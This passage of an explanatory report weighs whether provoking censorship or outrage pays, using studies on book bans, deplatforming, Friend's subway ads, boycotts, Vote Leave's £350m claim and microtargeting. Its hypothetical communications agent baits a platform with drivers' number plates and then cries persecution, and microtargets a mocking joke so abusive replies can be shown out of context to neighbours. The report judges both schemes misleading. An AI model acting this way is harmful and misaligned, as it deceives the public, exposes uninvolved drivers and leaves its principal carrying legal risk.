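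Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could not see loans at individual libraries, so their figures do not show what happened where the bans applied. Education Week (2023) reported a more local study. Schools in districts that had faced a book challenge in 2021–22 were 55 percent less likely than other schools to have acquired any of 65 new books about LGBTQ characters. Those districts may already have been less keen on such books. But if the challenges did deter librarians from acquiring them, they hurt books that nobody had banned, so their authors could not use a ban for publicity.

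### The censorship nobody hears about

Suppose companies send 1,000 legal threats in a year. In 990 cases the recipient deletes the material and says nothing. The other ten recipients publicise their threats and attract huge audiences. Anyone who collects examples from the news will find only those ten, and may conclude that threats always backfire, when only 1 percent do.

Jansen and Martin acknowledge this problem in their own collection of cases, which has no control group. Completely successful censorship leaves no record to study, so they turn to partial successes, which are known to a few insiders or specialists but not to the public. They conclude that the powerful side usually wins, and that the exceptions are memorable because they are surprising.

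Some suppression works without a censor acting against anyone in particular. In early 2025 a list of words flagged by the United States government became public. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, found that economists at universities more dependent on federal money then reduced their use of those words about race, gender and the environment, relative to other American and British economists. Self-censorship seems to explain the drop better than cancelled grants do. This kind of suppression can be harder to publicize, because an economist who quietly drops a topic has no banned paper to show a journalist.

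This bias may affect communications agents in particular. Language models learn from published writing, which often recounts Streisand's lawsuit but rarely mentions people who complied with a lawyer's letter. An agent that relies on what it has read may therefore greatly overestimate how much attention a ban will draw.

### Baiting a censor

Some senders try to get themselves censored. According to Jansen and Martin, film promoters have sought restrictive age ratings to make their films more tempting. Jansen and Martin think the Streisand effect clearly does not serve the public when publicists stage events to trigger it.

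The art collective MSCHF turned the tactic into a game, the "Cease & Desist Grand Prix". It sold racing shirts, each with the logo of one of eight large companies, and promised a hat to everyone who had bought the shirt of the first company to send a cease-and-desist letter. The shirts sold out and Subway won, according to Hyvärinen, writing for the intellectual property firm Potter Clarkson. Targeting eight companies made a reaction much more likely than targeting one. If each company independently had a 30 percent chance of sending a letter, the chance of at least one letter would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 percent.

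MSCHF announced what it was doing, so it was clear why the letter came. Other senders hide that they are trying to provoke a response, which makes it important to distinguish being censored from arranging to be removed.

Publicising a threat after it arrives is not baiting. Suppose the council's lawyers order the charity to delete its survey figure, which is correct, and the charity publishes their letter. Draft B was worth sending without the letter, and residents learn something true about the council from it.

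Suppose the agent adds drivers' number plates to a post because it knows that the platform deletes personal details. When the post disappears, the agent announces that the platform is silencing parents. Even if the post was accurate, the announcement is misleading, because the deletion had nothing to do with parents or school streets. A good check is to ask whether the platform would also have deleted a drivers' post that listed parents' number plates. If so, the charity has no grounds to claim persecution. If not, the complaint has some merit, even though the charity broke the rule on purpose.

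A true message can contain bait as well, as it would if the agent put the council's crest above the survey figure only in the hope of a letter from its lawyers. (Protesters who openly break a rule because they object to the rule are in a different position, since the rule is their subject.)

### What the agent would have to predict

Provoking opposition spreads a message only if the target reacts, people notice the reaction, and they then pay attention to the message itself. An agent can test a joke on a small audience before posting it widely, but it has no similar way to test how a council's legal department will react.

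Targets may not react as the sender hopes. Techdirt's *Are Overly Aggressive Trademark Lawyers Learning Not To Be Such Assholes* describes at least one large company taking the Grand Prix in good humour. When MSCHF cut up a spot painting by the artist Damien Hirst and sold the spots separately, Hirst never responded, according to NYU JIPEL, a law journal. MSCHF could still sell the spots for $480 each, but a campaign that depended on Hirst's anger would have failed.

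Provoking a strong reaction can leave a communicator with less attention than provoking none. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers by large platforms. The researchers compared each influencer with others banned later, using Google searches and Wikipedia page views to measure interest in the person regardless of platform. Wikipedia views rose at first, but a year after a ban they were 43 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and searches were 63 percent lower. Temporary bans also reduced attention, and influencers banned for misinformation seem to have lost more than the rest. The researchers think the true losses may be larger, because the scandal behind a ban tends to raise interest in the person.

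Whole communities can lose out in the same way. In 2022 technology companies withdrew their services from Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that this briefly raised public awareness of the forum and failed to shut it down, but cut its activity and traffic by about half. Half the core members stayed, while roughly 87 percent of casual users left. Casual readers matter most to a charity trying to win over undecided neighbours.

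Suppose the charity's page reaches 4,000 people a week, and the number-plate post has a 60 percent chance of getting the page removed. If the local paper covers one removal in ten, in a story that reaches 30,000 people, the post gains 0.6 × 0.1 × 30,000 = 1,800 readers on average. It also loses an average of 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,400 readers for each week a removal lasts. An agent that had learned from famous cases might expect the paper to cover half of all removals. It would then predict a gain of 9,000 readers and go ahead.

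The principal bears the consequences of that mistake, because it owns the page and receives the lawyers' letters. Nike sued the art collective MSCHF over its "Satan Shoes", which were modified Nike trainers, and MSCHF quickly gave in, according to National Law Review. In a later case, a court barred MSCHF from advertising its "Wavy Baby" shoes while the dispute continued, according to JD Supra's *Wavy Baby Waves Goodbye to its Attempt at Humor*. A small charity could lose its savings in a lawsuit, whereas an art collective may be able to treat one as part of the work.

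The provocation also harms other people. The drivers whose number plates the agent published did not agree to take part, and groups that platforms have treated unfairly will find it harder to be believed. The censor's side may also raise more money. After book bans began, Republican candidates mentioned them far more often in fundraising emails, and in conservative states with bans their small donations rose by about 30 percent relative to Democrats'. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues caution that the bans may not have caused the rise. Still, a controversy that sells a few more copies of a book can also help fund the next campaign against it.

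## Whether provoked outrage pays for companies

Companies keep sales records, so they can check whether a controversy helped sales. According to the economist Alan Sorensen in Stanford GSB's *When Is Bad Publicity Good?* (2011), the problem for most companies is either that people don't know about their product or that they don't think it is any good. Outrage might make a product better known but also worsen people's opinion of it.

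It therefore helps to separate four outcomes: how many people notice the company, what they think of it, what they buy, and what they still think of it once the row is over. A communications agent can measure attention within hours, but it may wait months for sales figures and years to learn about lasting reputation.

### Bad reviews of unknown books

The best-known evidence that bad publicity can increase sales comes from a study of novels. In *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010) looked at 244 hardcover novels, released from 2001 to 2003, that the New York Times had reviewed at full length. They tracked each book's weekly sales for up to four weeks on either side of its review. Comparing these books with unreviewed novels would have been misleading, because the newspaper may pick books that were going to sell anyway.

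They also had to tell good reviews from bad ones. Most of a review describes the plot, so they picked out the sentences that seemed to contain opinions, shuffled them and scored each one separately. They counted a review as bad if fewer than half of those sentences were positive.

Sales of a new novel usually fall week by week, so the researchers modelled the change from one week to the next:

ln(this week's sales ÷ last week's sales) = effect of the review + effects of the season, the book's age and so on

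For bad reviews of little-known authors, the estimated effect was 0.372. That multiplies sales by e^0.372, or 1.45, which is a rise of 45 percent. The other groups came out like this:

| Author's earlier books | Good review | Bad review |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | +41% | +45% |
| Two to nine | +32% | +15% |
| Ten or more | +52% | −15% |

(The paper gives the last figure as 15 percent, though its coefficient of −0.145 works out at 13.5 percent.)

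The 45 and 15 percent figures are less precise than people often make them sound. A 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from roughly −2 to +115 percent, and the second is based on only 23 books. But the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. For the 33 books with city-level sales data, reviews had a much larger effect in New York, where more people read the newspaper. This suggests that the reviews did change sales.

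Berger and colleagues think bad reviews helped unknown authors by making readers aware of their books. Two experiments support this. In one, 252 people read a good or bad review of either a new John Grisham thriller or an invented book called "The Report". A bad review made people less keen to buy Grisham's book, whether the researchers asked immediately or after a long series of other tasks. It also put people off "The Report" at first, but after the delay they were about as likely to want it whichever review they had read.

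The other experiment, with 137 people, added a comparison with books whose reviews the participants had not read. After a delay, a bad review reduced interest in Grisham's book but raised interest in the unknown one, though the rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People were more aware of the unknown book, though they didn't think any better of it, and this awareness accounted for much of their extra interest. They apparently still remembered the title after they had forgotten the criticism.

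A hypothetical café illustrates the trade-off between gaining and losing customers. Its rude poster starts a row that reaches 10,000 people. Of those who had never heard of the café, 2 percent will now try it. Of those who had heard of it, 10 percent are already customers, and the row drives away a fifth of those customers.

| | Café known to 5 percent | Café known to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| People who learn that it exists | 9,500 | 1,000 |
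| New customers | 190 | 20 |
| Existing customers reached | 50 | 900 |
| Customers lost | 10 | 180 |
| Net change | +180 | −160 |

With these numbers, the row benefits the café only if fewer than half of the people it reaches already know the café. Even a little-known café can lose out if the row mostly reaches people who know it. Berger and colleagues point out that bad customer reviews on Amazon reduce sales even of obscure books, probably because anyone reading the reviews has already found the book.

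The evidence from novels is an imperfect guide to outrage. A critic who finds the characters thin isn't morally offended, and the novelists weren't trying to annoy anyone. People also probably forget that a critic disliked a book more easily than they forget that a company insulted them. Even so, Berger and colleagues suggest that small producers may want to "fan the flames" of negative publicity.

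### Startups that try to provoke

That advice may not suit little-known startups, though they seem ideal candidates for it. In *Tweeting like Elon?*, Seigner, Milanov and colleagues (2023) analysed 369,142 tweets by 268 new companies, using venture capital funding as a sign of status. Provocative language reduced engagement with tweets from companies without such funding and increased it for companies that had it.

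*Should startups tweet like Elon to get attention?* (Ham, 2023) examined American technology startups' tweets before and after the companies received funding. Provocative language included swearing, antagonism and expressions of violence or law-breaking.

Bad publicity can help an unknown novelist while provocation hurts an unknown startup, likely because a New York Times review reaches the paper's readers whether or not it is kind. A startup with few followers relies on people's reactions to spread its posts, so if they ignore a rude tweet, nobody else learns that the company exists. Provocation may therefore be least effective for the companies that need attention most, unless someone with a large audience responds.

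Startups that win funding also change in other ways, such as by hiring better writers, so status may not explain the whole difference the study found. The study also measured engagement by likes and retweets, so a tweet that spread widely through angry replies but got no likes or retweets would look like a failure.

Milder disagreement seems safer. Babson College summarises a related analysis of almost a million tweets from 791 funded startups, which separated words such as "disagree" and "rethink" from confrontational ones such as "crap". The milder words always came with more attention, while the confrontational ones did so only in some circumstances. An agent meant to attract attention could therefore try open disagreement before insults.

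None of this shows whether anyone bought anything. Erik Lundmark, one of the researchers, told Ham that repeated "Twitter tantrums" might do long-term damage even if they seem to work at the time.

### When opponents make a brand more attractive

Outrage can also improve how some people feel about a company. Kermani's idea in *When Your Outrage Is Not Mine* (2022) came from Nike's 2018 advert with Colin Kaepernick, an American football player who had knelt during the national anthem to protest against police brutality. Opponents burned their Nike shoes on camera. Other people then announced they would buy more Nike products, and Kermani wondered whether the opponents' anger had persuaded them.

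In one experiment, 268 Republicans read about an unfamiliar sports retailer that had refused to stop selling guns. They then saw a tweet attacking the decision, from either "Democrat for Gun Control" or "Republican for Gun Control". Half the tweets were calm, and half used capital letters and exclamation marks. In earlier tests, people had judged the two versions equally disapproving, so the tweets differed in how much outrage they expressed.

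A similar experiment used 207 students, none of them opposed to diversity initiatives, and a clothing brand that promoted diversity. This time the critic was either a Trump supporter or a fan of the Chicago Bulls, a rival basketball team. Participants in both experiments rated how connected they felt to the brand on a seven-point scale:

| Participants | Critic | Calm criticism | Outraged criticism |
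|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrat | 4.85 | 5.46 |
| Republicans | Republican | 5.04 | 4.96 |
| Students | Trump supporter | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Students | Chicago Bulls fan | 3.90 | 3.33 |

Outrage helped the brand only when it came from people with opposing values. (The drop for the Bulls fan could be due to chance.) Republicans who saw an outraged Democrat also said they were more likely to shop at the retailer, averaging 5.91 out of 7, compared with 5.28 for those who saw a calm Democrat. Kermani found that participants saw the outrage as a threat to their values and supported the brand to defend them. The effect was weaker when few people had endorsed the angry tweet. It also extended to other brands that supported the same value, so a company that provokes outrage may be helping its competitors.

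Kermani, Noseworthy and Darke later published this research in a psychology journal as *Getting political* (2024). It is good evidence about liking, but it doesn't show that a company should seek opposition. Participants compared outraged criticism with calm criticism, not with no criticism, so outraged criticism may be better for a brand than calm criticism but still worse than none. The researchers also measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought.

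In an article for The Conversation, the researchers warn that companies whose customers disagree about an issue risk driving some of them away. Suppose a brand has 1,000 customers who share its position and 1,000 who oppose it. If a row over the issue leads the first group to spend 5 percent more and a tenth of the second group to leave, the brand loses twice as much in sales as it gains.

The brands in these experiments had taken a position that their supporters cared about, much as Draft B does on Mill Lane. Draft C only makes fun of drivers, so it is closer to three other experiments by Kermani, which used adverts that mocked a group of people. Outraged comments turned onlookers against the brand when the advert was seriously offensive. Calm or humorous criticism did more damage than outrage when the advert was only mildly offensive, because the outrage seemed excessive. A company that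 tells a mild joke may therefore suffer less from furious critics than from calm or humorous ones, but that doesn't mean it benefits from the fury.

### Friend's subway posters

Friend is the clearest recent case of a company that welcomed hostility. It sells a pendant that listens to its wearer all day and comments by text message. In September 2025 it bought more than 11,000 adverts in New York subway carriages, 1,000 platform posters and 130 street-level panels for over $1 million, according to Dupré's *New Yorkers Are Defacing This AI Startup’s Million-Dollar Ad Campaign*. Passengers soon wrote "Get real friends" and "Surveillance capitalism" on the adverts.

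In *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about* (Roytburg, 2025), the founder, Avi Schiffmann, says he left white space on the posters to invite defacement, though he wasn't sure it would happen. Futurism's *I'm 22 and This Is Deep* quotes him explaining, "The picture of the billboard is the billboard." Most people would see a defaced poster in someone else's photograph, and Friend would pay nothing for that. *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* (Popa, 2026) reports that he also promoted and attended a protest against his own adverts.

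Some people suspected the company of writing the graffiti itself, because identical phrases appeared on several posters. Schiffmann denied it. If the suspicion were true, the company would have faked opposition as well as provoking it.

The campaign won attention. Strangers stopped Roytburg three times to ask about the necklace, and the beer company Heineken responded with its own advert. Fortune (2025) reported that by early October Friend had sold about 3,000 pendants and shipped 1,000 of them, for total revenue of roughly $348,000. These figures include orders from before the campaign, which had only just begun, so they don't show how many sales came from the posters. At $129 each, Friend would have needed to sell about 7,750 more pendants to bring in $1 million, before manufacturing costs. Schiffmann also said that each pendant cost him an "unfathomable" amount if its owner used it.

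Other estimates of Friend's sales vary widely. Protos' *Friend AI spent millions on mimicking friendship* says the company had sold only about 1,000 necklaces, which may be the number shipped. Outfront, which sold Friend the advertising space, cites a magazine headline that put the number of buyers at 200,000. Even at the original price of $99, that would have brought in almost $20 million, more than fifty times what Schiffmann reported. An agent that relied on that headline would conclude that the provocation had been a great commercial success.

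Friend soon shifted its focus from the pendant to a chatbot on its website, as Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup ‘Friend’ Pivots to Website* reports. The chatbot was free, and Schiffmann hoped it would make people want the pendant. In July 2026 the company released a new $249 pendant that speaks aloud. The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026) still used sales figures from the previous autumn, and said the posters had become better known for the backlash than for sales.

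The relaunch also gives some idea of Friend's lasting reputation. Several technology sites covered it, which is more free publicity than most startups get after selling 3,000 units. But the coverage was not warm. In *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*, Wright (2026) called the company "infamous" for its first campaign, which had also run in Los Angeles, Chicago and Paris. Ten months later, people remembered both the product and why they disliked it, unlike the readers who forgot a bad review of "The Report".

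The posters may not fully explain the weak sales. Roytburg wore the pendant for two weeks and found that it often couldn't hear her and took seven to ten seconds to answer. Better publicity wouldn't have fixed those problems, and might even have made things worse by drawing more reviewers to the pendant.

### American Eagle's jeans

It is much harder to establish whether the US clothing chain American Eagle intended to provoke outrage. In July 2025 it launched a campaign with the slogan "Sydney Sweeney Has Great Jeans". In one video Sweeney, a blonde, blue-eyed actress, played on the words "jeans" and "genes", and critics accused the company of hinting at eugenics. President Trump praised the advert.

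The company replied that the campaign had always been about the jeans, but its head of marketing had told trade journalists before the launch that it was going to push buttons. Both statements could be true, since a company can want a cheeky advert without wanting a national argument about eugenics. The no-objection question doesn't settle the matter either. A famous actress and a pun might well sell jeans if nobody complained. If so, the company at most foresaw the opposition.

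American Eagle said its campaigns with the actress Sydney Sweeney and the American football player Travis Kelce together brought in more than 700,000 new customers. But the brand's comparable sales, which exclude the effect of opening and closing shops, rose by only 1 percent in the third quarter (August to October 2025). They rose by 11 percent at Aerie, a sister brand that Sweeney did not advertise.

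The two claims are compatible. If each of the 700,000 new customers spent $50, they would have added $35 million, or about 2.5 percent of the whole company's quarterly revenue of roughly $1.4 billion. Some would have come anyway, since a large retailer gains new customers every quarter, and some old customers may have left. But the brand's comparable sales had fallen 3 percent in the previous quarter, so the campaign may have helped stop a decline. It is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the controversy rather than from Sweeney, Kelce or the clothes.

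### What boycotts do to sales

Boycott calls are more hostile than angry replies, and sales records can show whether people act on them. The best evidence concerns Goya, an American food company. Opponents called for a boycott after its chief executive praised President Trump in July 2020. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) found in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* that posts about the boycott outnumbered posts urging people to buy Goya's products, but sales still rose by 22 percent. Much of the increase came from first-time buyers in heavily Republican counties.

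This looks like Kermani's effect in actual sales, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. If it faded steadily, Goya gained about 0.6 percent of a year's sales. An agent that measured only the first week would have greatly overestimated the gain.

Bud Light, by contrast, lost sales. In April 2023 the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted the beer on Instagram, and conservatives called for a boycott. The same three researchers reported in the Harvard Business Review in 2024 that sales over the next three months were about 28 percent lower than in the same months of earlier years. By that drop alone, the brand would lose about 7 percent of a year's sales, or eleven times Goya's gain in relative terms. Bud Light also lost its place as America's best-selling beer.

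The difference probably lies in who was angry. Many of the people angry with Bud Light drank it and could switch to a similar beer on the same shelf. Goya's regular customers, many of them Latino, mostly kept buying. Neither company seems to have wanted a boycott, so these cases show what hostility can do to sales but not how well deliberate provocation works.

### When outrage pays

A company is most likely to profit from outrage when few people who hear about it already know the company, and the people it angers would never have been customers. The company also needs someone with a large audience to spread the story, and a product good enough to sell to the people who come to look. Friend was little known and got plenty of publicity, but its product was poor and its posters were expensive. Bud Light was already famous, and it angered its own drinkers.

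Even when these conditions hold, the company may not need to provoke anyone. The brands in Kermani's experiments and Goya's chief executive expressed a view, and the angry reaction from opponents strengthened support. The evidence for this effect therefore comes mostly from opposition that was foreseen rather than deliberately provoked. There is much less evidence that a company gains by choosing a worse message to cause more anger.

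Famous provocations, like famous attempts at censorship, are a biased sample because people forget the ones that drew no reaction. The startup study is valuable partly because it includes thousands of tweets that got little attention. The people who tell stories of successful provocation also often benefit from them. Outfront sells advertising space, and a founder whose posters people have defaced looks cleverer if he planned the reaction.

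Companies also have an advantage over campaigners who need to win a vote. Someone who hates Friend can refuse to buy a pendant, but can't stop anyone else from buying one.

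## Provocation in political campaigns

In a referendum, each voter a campaign angers can cancel out one it wins over. Provocation can still help if the angry people were never going to vote for the campaign's side, and if their anger gets everyone else thinking about a subject that favours the campaign. Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, tried this in 2016.

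### The £350 million claim

Vote Leave's red bus carried the slogan "We send the EU £350 million a week" and suggested funding the National Health Service (NHS) instead. The figure came from Britain's gross contribution, which ignores the rebate that Margaret Thatcher had negotiated. Britain never sent the rebate to Brussels, and part of what it did send came back as support for farming, research and other projects. ITV's *When £350m for the NHS isn't £350m for the NHS* (2016) gives the official figures for 2014:

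| | Per year | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Gross contribution | £19.1 billion | £365 million |
| After the rebate | £14.7 billion | £285 million |
| After the rebate and EU payments to Britain | £9.9 billion | £190 million |

The slogan therefore overstated what Britain sent by about 23 percent and the net cost by about 84 percent. It overstated the amount sent by even more for 2015, when Britain paid just under £250 million a week, according to Treasury figures used in Full Fact's *UK Statistics Authority calls £350m EU membership fee claim "potentially misleading"* (2016).

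The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, called the claim potentially misleading in April 2016 and misleading in May. In *Letter from Sir Andrew Dilnot to Dominic Cummings* (2016), the authority's chair told Vote Leave's campaign director that Britain did not pay £19.1 billion each year. The campaign kept using the figure, and Boris Johnson repeated it as foreign secretary a year after the vote. In *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to Foreign Secretary* (2017), the authority's next chair called this "a clear misuse of official statistics".

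The main version of the campaign's claim called £350 million the "official bill" of EU membership. But Cummings later wrote in *How the Brexit referendum was won* that the campaign sometimes said "we send the EU £350m" "to provoke people into argument", and that this worked much better than he had expected. Woodcock (2021) reports in *Brexit might have been a mistake, says Vote Leave supremo Dominic Cummings* that he agreed in a BBC interview that the figure was a deliberate trap, meant to drive the people running the Remain campaign crazy.

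The slogan can be compared with its nearest alternative, as with the joke added to Draft B. They differ only in that the slogan says "send" where the alternative says "official bill". Cummings said the campaign made that change to provoke the argument, which senders rarely admit, so the provocation was deliberate. The slogan was also misleading, which makes it false bait.

Cummings still defends the figure. In April 2016 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that Britain's statistics office recorded £19.1 billion as "debited" from the country, and compared this to a debit on a bank statement. The chair, Andrew Tyrie, replied that the rebate never left the Treasury. The exchange lasted ten questions and appears in the committee's *The economic and financial costs and benefits of UK membership* (2016). In his essay, Cummings accepts that Britain got back roughly half the money. He treats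 the choice between the gross and net figures as a dispute about fairness, and contrasts it with what he calls flat lies from the other side.

His defence supports the phrase "official bill" better than the word "send". If a shop rings up £19 of groceries and takes off £4 for a voucher, the receipt lists £19, but the customer pays only £15.

### How a rebuttal can help

Gaber and Fisher (2022), in *Strategic Lying*, use the £350 million claim as their leading example of a wider tactic, telling a lie to move the news to a subject that favours the liar. The lie attracts attention, and the rebuttals repeat it. Gaber and Fisher give three signs of the tactic: politicians knowingly repeat a blatant untruth and put up with the criticism, the lie keeps attention on a subject that helps them or off one that doesn't, and it is striking enough for the media to amplify.

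The idea draws on agenda-setting theory, the theory that people think an issue is more important the more coverage it gets. A voter could therefore disbelieve the £350 million figure and still spend the campaign thinking about the cost of membership instead of its benefits. Gaber's example in The Conversation's *‘Strategic Lies’* is an eight-minute television interview in which ITV repeatedly challenged Johnson over the claim. Johnson may have lost the argument about the figure, but the whole interview was about Britain's payments to Europe.

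A case from the 2019 general election gives some idea of how widely a correction can spread. The Conservatives posted an edited video in which Labour's Brexit spokesman, Keir Starmer, seemed unable to answer a question that he had answered. The clip had more than a million views, and a single BBC report about the editing had 1.1 million on Twitter. Some people presumably saw both, and those who saw only the report learned that the Conservatives had doctored a video, which was bad publicity for the party.

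Whether a correction helps the liar probably depends on whether the true facts still support the liar's message. Remain campaigners could not correct the £350 million figure without telling voters that Britain paid the EU a great deal of money every week. Cummings made much the same point to the BBC when he said that the figure got everyone discussing the true "balance sheet". By contrast, correcting the invented claim that drivers injured four children on Mill Lane would tell people that drivers had injured none, and would make the charity look dishonest.

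Provoking opponents with a false claim may therefore work best for senders who also have a good true one. ITV suggested that Vote Leave could have offered the NHS £190 million a week instead. That would have been a strong slogan, but Remain would have had less to dispute.

Gaber wrongly writes that Cummings did not try to defend the figure in Cummings's essay. This matters because a strategic liar has to know that the claim is untrue, and Cummings says it was true. The term "false bait" avoids this dispute because it also covers misleading claims.

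### Whether the claim won votes

The claim spread, and many people kept believing it. An Ipsos poll in mid-June 2016, seven weeks after the regulator's first criticism, found that 78 percent of people had heard the claim, 47 percent thought it was true and 39 percent thought it was false (What UK Thinks, *Have you heard of the claim that Britain sends £350 million*). King's College London's *Brexit misperceptions* (2018) found that 42 percent of those who had heard the claim still believed it two years later. About 65 percent of Leave supporters did, compared with 20 percent of Labour supporters who had backed Remain.

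The claim's effect on the result is much harder to determine. In the last week of the campaign, the pollster Savanta asked people how the claim had affected them. According to What UK Thinks, 37 percent said it made them more likely to vote Leave, 16 percent said it made them more likely to vote Remain, and 46 percent said it made no difference. But people who have already chosen a side tend to credit any argument that supports it. The belief figures have the same weakness, because supporting Leave may have led people to believe the claim.

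Cummings thinks Leave would have lost without the argument about £350 million and the NHS. He cites the campaign's research and the closeness of the vote, which would have gone the other way if about 600,000 people had chosen differently. He also quotes Remain's director of strategy, Andrew Cooper, who said the claim's power "can't be overstated". Both men had seen private research, but Cummings may want credit for his own idea, and Cooper may prefer to blame the loss on a clever trick. Cummings himself warns that people take winners' explanations too seriously, and that Leave may have won despite his ideas.

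Even if he is right, his claim is about the whole argument, including the promise of money for the NHS. To learn what the provocation added, Vote Leave would have had to show "we send £350 million" to one random group of voters and an accurate figure to another, and compare how the two groups voted. Gaber and Fisher accept that nobody can establish direct causation. They point to polling in which sovereignty and immigration were the main reasons for voting Leave, but neither reason is obviously about what Britain paid the EU each week.

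### Two protests in Houston

On May 21, 2016, two groups of protesters faced each other outside an Islamic centre in Houston, Texas. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts, had advertised both rallies on Facebook pages it controlled from St Petersburg. Its Heart of Texas page advertised a rally against the "Islamization of Texas", and its United Muslims of America page advertised a rival rally for the same time and place.

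Senate investigators put the agency's spending on the operation at $200, according to *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* (Hendrix, 2021). About a dozen people came to the first rally and as many as 100 to the second, so the agency spent less than $2 per person at the upper estimate. The $200 probably excludes wages and the work of building up the pages, which eventually had more than 250,000 and 325,000 followers.

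Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin later interviewed 14 people connected with the event, including counter-protesters, local organisers and journalists. Heart of Texas had appealed to a huge online audience but drew only a dozen people. The researchers found that the counter-protest was much bigger because existing activist networks had brought people out, and interviewees said they had organised it in response to the Heart of Texas page.

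The agency may therefore have hardly needed its second page, because its fake campaign against Islam provoked real opponents who did most of the organising. The researchers could not interview the anti-Muslim protesters, so less is known about why they came. Local journalists reported the confrontation but seemed uninterested in who had called the rallies.

One counter-protester laughed after learning of the Russian role, but felt that opposing hateful people had been worthwhile whoever started it. The researchers could not say whether being duped matters if a person's motives were real. It can matter once the deception comes out. In 2018 Facebook removed an event page for a counter-protest in Washington because a Russian operative had been involved. The real organisers lost a way to reach people, and one complained that they now looked like "Russian pawns".

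Russian operators still use real people in this way, now with some help from AI. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America. The campaign ran a research centre whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them, as *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that the campaign could use against Ukraine.

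A government that denies a fake document tells more people about it, so the denials may have helped the campaign. They may equally have stopped the story from spreading, and there is no sign that the operators counted on them. It is unclear whether ChatGPT wrote any of the claims that officials denied. The operators mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Because they were reporting to a superior, the operators also had a reason to exaggerate their success.

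OpenAI banned an Iranian group at the same time. The group had generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. As in Houston, the operators reached more people by working through real organisations. They invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under those names. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

### Angering one group to impress another

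The Texas Tribune reports that Facebook's top lawyer told senators the adverts for the two Houston rallies had most likely gone to different audiences. If so, few people on either side would have seen both. Microtargeting, which means sending different messages to small groups chosen by their personal data, makes it easy to keep audiences separate.

On Mill Lane, the agent could send Draft C only to people whose data suggest that they drive to the school. Suppose 40 reply, most of them mildly annoyed but three abusive. The agent puts the three abusive replies into an advert for parents and undecided neighbours, under the words "This is what we are up against". The neighbours never see the joke that provoked these replies. The replies are genuine, but the neighbours get a false idea of how drivers behave and who started the row.

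This would solve the charity's problem with the ordinary feed, which showed the joke mainly to the drivers it mocked. Kermani's experiments also suggest it could work, since people felt closer to a brand after seeing its opponents' outrage. The risk is that a driver might show the joke to a neighbour.

Journalists may not notice how a campaign spends most of its money. Vote Leave spent about 98 percent of its marketing budget on digital advertising and placed nearly a billion targeted adverts. Cummings writes that nobody reported on how it spent that money, although the press gave plenty of coverage to a few posters.

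Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether tailoring a message to people makes it more persuasive. The gains have generally been small or absent. In a 2023 study, the political scientist Ben Tappin and colleagues found that targeting people by one attribute worked as well as targeting them by several, according to MIT News. The benefit also varied a lot between the two policies they tested.

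Language models can write a separate message for every voter, which might have changed this. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal details about the people it was writing for. Participants read a message tailored to their real details, one tailored to false details, or the best untargeted message. All three kinds persuaded people, but the correctly tailored messages did no better on average than the untargeted one. Hackenburg and Margetts caution in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that newer models or other methods might do better.

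Argyle and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. AI messages moved people's attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring the message nor letting people converse with the AI was clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

Some evidence supports the other side. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) matched adverts to people's personalities and estimated that about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 would find a matched advert persuasive. However, the study measured how persuasive people thought the adverts were, and someone can find an advert persuasive without changing their mind. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove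 the benefit of matching.

Testing tailored messages on simulated voters might mislead an agent. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which tests on simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. The behaviour of real people who used these chatbots did not differ significantly from that of people who used chatbots without personalisation.

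These experiments measured how well a message persuades the person who reads it. None of them tested the Mill Lane scheme, in which the charity would use targeting to stop neighbours from seeing the joke. Targeting could be useful for this even if tailoring a message did not make it more persuasive.

The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the best-known microtargeting firm, is good evidence that a company misused people's data, but not that it changed an election. The British consultancy obtained personal data on millions of Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Accounts differ on how far the campaign used the firm's personality profiles, which the firm had a commercial reason to boast about. Measuring the effect on votes would have required withholding the adverts from a random group of voters, and no such test is public.

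### What voters think of AI outreach

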